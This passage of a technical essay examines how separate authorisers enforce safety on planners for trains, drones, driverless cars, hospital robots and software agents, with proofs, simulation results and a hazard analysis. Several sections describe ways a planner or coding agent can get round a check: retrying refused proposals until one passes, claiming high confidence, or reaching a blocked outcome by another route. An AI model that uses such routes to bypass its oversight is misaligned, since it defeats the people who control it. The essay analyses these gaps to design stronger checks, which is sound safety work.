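The standard also covers drones that leave their authorised space. If wind pushes B off course, its provider marks the flight as nonconforming and shares the area where B may now be. If B cannot return to its plan, the flight becomes contingent, and others must plan around the emergency. A provider can report either state without submitting the version codes, because other operators need to know where B is, whether or not anyone permitted it to be there. An authoriser for software agents needs a similar way to record actions that happened without permission.

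The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised the delivery companies Wing and Zipline in July 2024 to share airspace near Dallas using traffic management services of this kind. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight, to replace case-by-case approvals. Under the companion Part 146, the FAA would certify firms that provide services such as keeping flights apart. The proposal would also put the conflict check in a regulated service, separate from the drone's autopilot.

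The regulation, the standard and the proposed US rules describe what operators and providers must do. They are not evidence of how often drones come too close in practice.

### Roads: reserving a path through a junction

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone published a reservation system for driverless cars in 2004. An approaching car asks a junction manager for the space and time it needs to cross. If car A has reserved the centre of the junction from 5.0 to 5.6 seconds from now, and car B requests it from 5.4 to 6.0, the manager rejects B's request because the times overlap by 0.2 seconds. B can slow down and ask for a later slot.

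A car with a reservation stores the details and tries to meet them, according to *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024), but it still does its own driving. In the version described by *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), the first car to request a slot gets it. After rejecting a request, the intersection manager also limits how far away a later request may come from, which can stop cars further back from taking the slots the rejected car needs.

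*Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes a later version by Vasirani and Ossowski that replaces first come, first served with an auction of slots to drivers who place different values on their time. Like the scheduling in Sterling's design, the auction can change without affecting the safety check, because it decides only who goes first.

In Dresner and Stone's simulations, delays were much shorter than with traffic lights when traffic was balanced and every car was autonomous. Requiring every car to be autonomous is demanding, because a human driver without a reservation can enter a slot that the manager has given to another car.

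### Test drives with three cars

*Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of coordination in public traffic at a T-junction in Ulm-Lehr, Germany. Cameras, radar and laser sensors sent data to a nearby server, which also communicated with three automated cars. The first car had priority on the main road. The second was turning left across its path, and the third was turning right from the side road. Normally, the second and third cars would have to wait for the first. The server could send the first car a request to give way so that the other two could turn at the same time.

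The server sent each car the locations of up to two points on its route, with a time window for passing each one. Each car then checked whether it could safely comply and planned its own motion. In the terms used for robots, the server planned for the group, and each car authorised its own part.

The researchers made 5 runs under normal priority rules, 12 with a planner that searched for the best order, and 20 with a planner trained by reinforcement learning. With either planner, the two cars that would normally have waited saved about 7 seconds each, while the car that gave way rarely lost more than 2. Average speed rose from under 5 metres per second to about 7.5.

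The drives show that the system can work on a real road, but they provide little evidence about its safety. Klimke and colleagues did not calculate safety measures for them, because the cars used three different motion planners that were not yet tuned to meet the time windows exactly. Safety drivers were on board, and starting conditions varied.

Simulations of the same junction give more reason for caution, because coordination made short gaps between cars more common. The researchers counted the scenarios in which one car entered a shared area less than a second after another had left it. With only automated cars, this happened in 3.8% of scenarios without coordination, 7.3% with the learned planner and 35.1% with the search-based planner. The search-based planner treated a gap of zero seconds as safe, so it used up the whole margin to save time. If the authoriser's rule had required a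 one-second gap, no planner could have shortened it to save time.

### One rejection cancels the manoeuvre

*Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (Mertens and Buchholz, 2025) extends the search-based approach to roundabouts, several kinds of junction and a narrow stretch of road. Suppose the server asks a left-turning car to leave the shared area within 8 seconds and a main-road car not to enter it before then. The cars would use the area at different times, so the plan is free of collisions if both comply. Each car checks its own request. If either car rejects its request, the server cancels the manoeuvre for all the cars and plans again.

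Cancelling the whole plan is necessary because each car's part is safe only if the others do theirs. But cancellation works only while every car can still return to the ordinary priority rules. Once a car is turning, the others must keep giving way until it has left the intersection, as they do in Casimiro and colleagues' protocol.

The researchers simulated each of 316 traffic situations for one minute with every combination of five methods and eleven shares of connected cars, which came to about 290 hours of traffic.

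| Connected cars | Measure | No coordination | First come, first served | Search-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Average wait | 4.6 s | 4.1 s | 4.0 s |
| 40% | Vehicles per hour | 1,180 | 1,204 | 1,216 |
| 40% | Critical encounters | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100% | Average wait | 5.1 s | 2.4 s | 1.8 s |
| 100% | Vehicles per hour | 1,166 | 1,376 | 1,387 |
| 100% | Critical encounters | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

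When all cars were connected, first come, first served achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in waiting time. A simple order is therefore a good starting point, especially since the search-based planner missed its 200-millisecond deadline at least once in 13.3% of scenarios. When the planner missed a deadline, the cars followed the previous plan for another cycle.

An encounter again counted as critical if the gap was under one second. The percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 35.1%, which was based on whole scenarios instead of individual encounters. The simulations did not include cyclists or pedestrians, and the results do not show how often a car rejected a request.

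A non-blocking supervisor can let a car wait forever while others keep saving time. To prevent this, Mertens and Buchholz give each car more weight the longer it waits. After 10 seconds at low speed, delaying it further counts twice as much.

A vehicle whose request is refused can also ask another. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) simulated cars on a motorway that ask another car to make room for a lane change. A car can decline by continuing to send its ordinary messages, and the request expires after half a second. When the nearest car behind in the target lane could not make enough room, the requesting car could ask the next one back, which noticeably increased the number of successful lane changes. Requests to that second car made up 20% to 30% of the attempts. Considering a third or fourth car added almost nothing.

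### What carries over to software agents

Suppose one software agent is restructuring a company's customer database while another uses it to send invoices. The company could treat the customer table like a section of track. Each agent would request the table for a named operation, and an authoriser would lock it for one agent until that agent finished. If the restructuring agent lost contact, the table would stay locked until the company had confirmed the table's state.

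Locking the table works because the company can list the table's possible uses and identify which ones conflict. A train can only move forward, stop or sometimes reverse along its rails, but a software agent can write a new program, call an unfamiliar service or persuade a person to act for it. Locking the table does not stop an agent from copying the customer records to a spreadsheet and working from there.

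Conflicts between software agents are also harder to detect. Two trains conflict if they need the same piece of track at the same time, but two agents can conflict without using any common resource. For example, one agent might promise customers that prices will not rise this year, and another might raise them a month later. An authoriser can detect this only by interpreting both actions, and a language model used for this will make mistakes that a check for overlapping track use would not.

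Vehicles also have a more reliable fallback than software agents. A stopped train is usually safe if the track around it stays reserved, and a drone can often land. An agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer may have taken money from one account without adding it to another. Its designers would need a way to complete or reverse the transfer before they could treat stopping as safe.

Train companies accept the interlocking's decision because the infrastructure manager controls the track. When agents from several companies negotiate a contract, there may be no such body, and each company can authorise only its own part.

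For these reasons, rail-style locks suit agent tasks that use a known resource in a few known ways, such as changing a database, spending from an account or releasing software. Designers can make more tasks fit this pattern by replacing general tools with specific ones, such as providing a "send invoice" tool instead of full access to the mail system. The agents then lose some of the flexibility that made them useful, a trade-off that railways also make by keeping trains on rails.

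## What a safety argument for the separation must show

A hospital that puts an authoriser between its planners and its robots needs a reason to believe that the robots will stay safe whatever the planners propose. A short, easily checked proof provides one if several premises hold, but in real systems they often fail.

### The proof and its premises

Let time run in steps, and extend the Simplex idea of a recoverable state from one machine to a group: the group is safe in that state, and the fallback, started there, would keep the whole group safe from then on. The premises are:

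1. The group starts in a recoverable state.
2. From a recoverable state, every joint action that the authoriser permits leads only to recoverable states.
3. Whenever the authoriser does not permit a joint action, the group carries out the fallback.
4. Nothing else can move the robots or operate their tools (complete mediation).
5. The fallback works in reality as it does in the model, and continues where it left off if it runs for several steps.
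6. The rule that defines "safe" covers the harms that matter.

The proof uses induction to show that the group is always in a recoverable state. This means showing that the group starts in one and that each step from a recoverable state leads to another. The group starts in a recoverable state by premise 1. From any recoverable state, it carries out either a permitted joint action or the fallback, by premises 3 and 4. A permitted action leads to a recoverable state by premise 2. After one step of the fallback, the rest of the fallback will keep the group safe by premise 5, so the new state is also recoverable. Because every recoverable state is safe, the group never breaks the rule. The proof does not use premise 6, but the conclusion has little value without it.

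The premises assume nothing about the planner, so a faulty, retrained or hostile planner cannot break the guarantee. In a group, however, premise 2 must also cover cases where the authoriser permits some robots' actions and refuses others. Suppose the authoriser refuses robot A's action, so A brakes, while robot B is driving close behind with permission to continue. The authoriser must already have checked that A's fallback is safe in combination with B's permitted move. Black-Box Simplex avoids the problem by switching the whole group to a stored sequence.

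In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a single car. Their theorem guarantees that every chosen action satisfies the safety constraints. But they require only the safety layer's own action to lead back to a state with a safe manoeuvre. They separately assume that the planner's actions lead to states the safety layer can handle. An authoriser for a group has to check this instead of assuming it.

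The same kind of induction works for software agents. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy of 24 rules, plus lists of exceptions. It also gives a way to prove that such a policy preserves an intended property over action sequences of any length. A language model writes the proof, and a program called Lean checks it, so a mistake by the model cannot produce a false guarantee. A person still has to choose the right property to prove.

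### Old data

The authoriser never has the exact current state. Suppose two robots approach each other at 2 m/s each and can brake at 2 m/s². Each needs 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, so there must be at least 2 metres between them when they start braking. If the authoriser's data are 0.2 seconds old, the robots, closing at 4 m/s, are 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 metres closer than the data show, so the measured gap must be at least 2.8 metres. If the authoriser checks every tenth of a second, the robots can close another 0.4 metres before the next check, which raises the minimum measured gap to 3.2 metres.

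An authoriser that ignored the delay might use the measured gap of 2.5 metres and permit both robots to continue when the real gap was 1.7 metres. Even if both braked immediately, they would collide while each was still moving at almost 0.8 m/s. Premise 2 must therefore hold for every state the group could have reached since the last measurement.

Adding robots can also make the data older. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones that take turns on a shared radio channel. With 5 milliseconds per turn, a full round takes 125 milliseconds for 25 drones and 500 milliseconds for 100. Each drone follows a route map computed in advance, adjusts its course to avoid crowds, and has a safety filter that keeps it away from its neighbours. By varying the length of a turn, the researchers could test the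 same delay with different numbers of drones.

| Length of a full round | Drones colliding, swarm of 25 | Swarm of 50 | Swarm of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 ms | 0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 250 ms | 7% | 48% | 95% |

Without the delay, no drones collided in swarms of any of these sizes. The results in the table are somewhat optimistic because the simulation drew a new measurement error every 10 milliseconds. When each error lasted until the next report, as it would on a real receiver, 6.3% of the drones in a swarm of 100 collided with a round of only 100 milliseconds.

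The researchers then used a small neural network to predict each neighbour's current position, and gave the predictions to different parts of the system. With 50 drones and two gates to fly through, 35% collided without predictions. Giving the predictions only to the routing layer made no difference, while giving them only to the filter cut collisions to 0.4%. Routing uses the average crowding nearby, which changes little in a quarter of a second, whereas the filter needs the position of each neighbour. An engineer with limited communication capacity should therefore use it for the safety check before the planner. However, the predictions slowed a swarm of 100 by about a quarter.

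Increasing the safety margin from 0.7 to 0.9 metres raised collisions from 48% to 72% in a swarm of 50 at a single gate. The drones could not keep that far apart in front of the gate, so the filter had to relax its constraints. When it cannot satisfy them all, this filter picks the least bad speed and direction and never orders an emergency stop, so it lacks the fallback that premise 3 requires. In the simulation, where drones can stop instantly, halting the whole swarm would have prevented further collisions but ended the mission.

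These results come from simulated flight in two dimensions, where drones keep flying after they collide. Ten runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 26% per run. Pooling 250 collision-free runs lowered the limit to 1.2%, but that limit applies only to the average over the conditions tested.

### Choosing among many proposals

Some authorisers judge proposals with a statistical test or a learned model, which sometimes permits an unsafe action by mistake. Suppose this happens with 1% of unsafe proposals. If a planner submits 50 unsafe proposals and carries out the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes is

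1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

provided that the errors are independent. If the test makes the same mistake on all 50 or on none, the chance stays at 1%. In the worst case, where no two errors ever occur together, it is 50%. The planner need not be hostile, because many planners generate several options and try another after a refusal.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows what is needed for a safety guarantee to hold however the planner selects from the permitted actions. The authoriser must produce a set of permitted actions, and the guarantee must limit the chance that this set contains any unsafe action. The worst possible planner will choose an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, and no planner can choose one otherwise. The chance that the worst possible planner carries out an unsafe action therefore equals the chance that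 the set contains one.

Over a whole period of operation, they prove that

chance of a violation ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range the authoriser considers possible. Each ε is the chance that the check makes an error at that step, and η is the chance that the design-time evidence, such as the proof that the fallback works, is wrong. Even if each ε is one in a million, ten checks a second for eight hours makes 288,000 checks, so the ε terms add up to 0.288 and the guarantee is almost useless.

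The ε terms disappear if the check is a fixed calculation that permits an action only when it is safe in every state within the range. If the gap between the two approaching robots is given as 2.9 to 3.3 metres, the authoriser would use 2.9. The remaining risk is that the range or the design is wrong. For a group, the range must cover all the robots at once. If 13 measurements have independent errors and each has a 95% chance of being within its limits, there is only a 51% chance that all 13 are.

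The authoriser can use a planner's suggestions to narrow the set of permitted actions, but it must not skip a check because the planner reports high confidence. Otherwise, a planner that always reported high confidence would bypass the check.

Wan and colleagues' theorem also assumes a single gate in front of the motors. They say the accounting would have to be redone for several gates, so the bound does not directly apply to checks divided among robots.

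Another weakness of testing a statistical check on old recordings is that refusals change what an agent proposes next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that recordings made without the check need not reveal how the agent and the check will behave together. For example, an agent refused permission to send a file might try to email a summary instead, and that attempt would not appear in recordings where the agent was allowed to send the file.

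### Situations the sensors cannot tell apart

Better statistics cannot replace missing information. Suppose a robot's camera sees no difference between an open doorway and a closed glass door. Driving on is safe in one case and unsafe in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance that the permitted set is faulty in the unsafe case, β is the chance of refusing the action in the safe case, and δ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For the glass door, δ is 0. An authoriser that refuses at most 10% of open doorways must therefore have a risk level of at least 90% at closed ones. If a second sensor raised δ to 0.7, the minimum would fall to 20%.

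The hospital can avoid the problem by keeping robots away from glass doors, or by permitting only actions that are safe in both cases, such as stopping before the doorway. If no proposal is safe in both, the robot must use its fallback. The theorem is a statistical analogue of the co-observability condition for divided supervisors, which requires that at least one supervisor able to stop an action can tell when to stop it.

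### When both layers make the same mistake

A second check adds little if it fails whenever the planner does. Suppose the planner's map omits an obstacle on one trip in 1,000, and the authoriser's own sensor misses the obstacle one time in 1,000. If these errors are independent, both occur on one trip in a million. If the authoriser uses the planner's map instead, it misses the obstacle whenever the planner does, so both fail on one trip in 1,000. Wang and colleagues warn of such shared failures in systems where one learned model both predicts the future and scores the planned action.

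Engineers can look for shared errors before they cause an accident. Under Or's definition, a permission is a silent failure if the evidence for it was insufficient, even if the action turned out to be safe. A hospital would therefore record a failure each time the authoriser let a robot through on an outdated map, including the many times the corridor happened to be clear.

A completely independent safety layer, however, has to ignore useful information. In Synergistic Simplex, a simple laser-based detector checks for obstacles that the car's learned detector has missed. With this detector alone, the safety layer would brake for obstacles in any lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let it also use the planner's learned lane detection, so that it brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane and just releases the throttle for those in the next lane.

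Whether the safety layer may use a piece of information depends on where it comes from:

- It may use lane detection because obstacle detection does not depend on it, nor it on obstacle detection.
- It may not use the output of an earlier step that the learned obstacle detector relies on, such as image cleaning, because one fault could then blind both detectors.
- It may not use anything computed from the learned detector's output, because this would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

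The guarantee applies when obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. If both fail, a shared safety layer is riskier than a separate one. Suppose the lane fault has a 20% chance of causing an accident directly and a 50% chance of misleading the shared safety layer. Suppose also that a missed obstacle, if uncorrected, has a 50% chance of causing an accident. By the paper's formulas, the total accident risk is 20% with a separate safety layer, 40% with a shared one and 60% with none.

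The independence test can also miss shared causes of failure. Lane and obstacle detection can pass it while using the same camera, because neither depends on the other. A dirty lens could then make both fail at once, which the guarantee excludes. Bansal and colleagues also assume that sensors do not fail and that obstacles stand still. Using the design for hospital robots would therefore require another argument to cover dirty lenses and the movement of other robots.

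### Who can act without the authoriser

Premise 4 is hard to test by looking at settings, because an agent blocked on one route may reach the same result by another. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from outcomes instead. For each outcome, it finds the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of participants that can bring the outcome about, but only if no member is missing.

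In their banking example, a case handler with direct access to payments can compensate a client alone, so the minimal coalition is {case handler}. If the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve one, the minimal coalition is {case handler, reviewer}. An authoriser controls an outcome only if it belongs to every minimal coalition for that outcome.

The researchers applied the method to three coding agents in 13 configurations, using 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the working folder. Some of the results were:

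| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One participant is enough | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default with a reviewing model | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 |

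Full access in Codex hardly changed which outcomes were possible, but 279 of them no longer required a second participant. OpenCode's plan mode restricts ordinary file editing, but a single agent could still achieve every outcome because it was able to run commands. Gemini CLI's plan mode, which removes command access, reduced the number of possible outcomes to 76.

Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. When Codex starts extra assistants, they receive the same authority as the first, so any of them can act alone. A reviewer can also hold too much authority. In Codex's automatic review mode, the reviewing model could cause 134 of the outcomes by itself, so planning and authorisation were not fully separate.

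If the researchers missed a route to an outcome, that outcome may need fewer participants than they found. They also count a reviewer as a full participant even if it approves everything, and they count two models as two participants even if both tend to make the same errors, as correlated voters in a panel do. The tables show only who has to take part, so a safety argument also needs tests of whether the reviewers stop anything.

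### What no proof of this kind covers

Like the proof for Black-Box Simplex, this proof holds even for an authoriser that refuses everything. As Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), ruling out more behaviour never violates a safety rule. A proof of safety therefore needs a separate argument that the group makes progress.

Perfect information does not guarantee progress either. In one of Mikołajczyk and colleagues' layouts, where a pillar stood in the swarm's path, 36% of the drones in swarms of 50 never reached the goal when positions were exact, compared with 8% when measurements were noisy. The researchers suggest that noise broke stand-offs in which each drone waited for the other. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems on roads. Repeated cautious waiting can end in deadlock,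 and a slightly assertive merge can avoid a collision but set off a chain of braking further back.

Schneider proved that an authoriser that only observes one run of the system and stops it when necessary can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it.

| Rule | Is it a safety property? | Reason |
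|---|---|---|
| Two robots are never in the corridor together | Yes | The violation happens when the second robot enters |
| Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation | No | However long the wait, the confirmation may still come |
| No robot waits more than five minutes | Yes | The violation happens when the five minutes are up |
| The robots' movements reveal nothing about which patients are ill | No | It depends on how the robots would have moved if other patients had been ill |

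Ray uses the payment rule to show why checking before each action does not help. If the authoriser permits the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If it refuses, it blocks a payment that would have been confirmed. The firm can instead require confirmation before payment, a stricter rule that the authoriser can enforce.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a refinement of Schneider's theory that separates actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, much as supervisory control separates controllable from uncontrollable events. For example, if robots may wait no more than five minutes, a monitor can observe the time passing but cannot prevent it. To keep within the limit, the authoriser would have to stop admitting other robots early enough for the waiting one to get through.

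The patient rule fails for a different reason. Telling whether one day's movements reveal an illness requires comparing them with other possible days. Rules that limit the purpose for which agents use information belong to the same class, according to Pandey and colleagues, who conclude that checks on agents' actions cannot fully enforce them. Designers have to analyse such rules before the system operates or replace them with stricter ones.

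Schneider's theory also treats stopping a program as harmless. Stopping a robot may cause harm, so a safety argument for machines needs premises 3 and 5 as well.

### Hazard analysis and the safety case

Premise 6 cannot be proved from the model, because a hazard missing from the model does not affect the calculation. Ma, Huang and colleagues make the same point about learned predictions, where better-calibrated probabilities cannot reveal a hazard that the model does not represent. Engineers look for such gaps with hazard analysis, often using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at MIT.

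STPA starts from the losses to prevent, such as injury to a patient, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analysts then draw who controls what, including people and departments, and what information each receives. For every command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "permit entry to the corridor", these might be:

| Way to be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
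| Not given when needed | A robot carrying urgent blood waits outside an empty corridor |
| Given when it causes a hazard | A enters while staff are evacuating patients through the corridor |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | A enters before B has left |
| Lasts too long or ends too soon | A uses a permission issued before the corridor closed |

The last step is to ask how each case could arise. In the evacuation case, the server permits A to use the corridor because no other robot is there. The server receives no signal from the fire alarm, which belongs to the estates department. The corridor became an escape route after a renovation, but nobody told the team that maintains the robots' rules. A therefore blocks a bed even though the server, the gate and the motors all work as designed. The proof about robot collisions still holds, because A does not collide with B.

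The rules must bar robots from entering the corridor when the alarm sounds or its signal is missing. They must also change the fallback during an alarm from "hold position" to leaving the corridor or moving into a side bay, because a robot that stopped inside would still block the bed. The hospital must require the estates department to report any change to escape routes, and name someone to update the rules.

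A safety case records this reasoning. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence. For the hospital, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Change that would require a new review |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the hazards in the corridor | STPA with nurses, cleaners and the fire officer | The corridor gets a new use |
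| Both robots can stop in the distance assumed | Braking tests with full loads on wet floors | Heavier loads or new wheels |
| The authoriser's data are never more than 0.2 seconds old | Measurements with every robot using the radio | More robots on the channel |
| No robot can move without permission | Inspection of every route to the motors, including the joystick | A new maintenance tool |
| The planner and the check do not share a map error | Tests that give each of them a wrong map | A supplier moves both to the same camera |
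| Staff report changes and faults | Records of past reports and what followed | A new contractor takes over cleaning |

If engineers replace the planner but keep the same state estimates, check and fallback, as Wan and colleagues require, most of this table stays the same. But more of a worse planner's proposals will fail the check, so its robots will use the fallback more often. If the hospital accepted the risk of robots stopping in corridors because they stopped only twice a day, it should review the claim that this risk is acceptable when a new planner makes them stop twice an hour.
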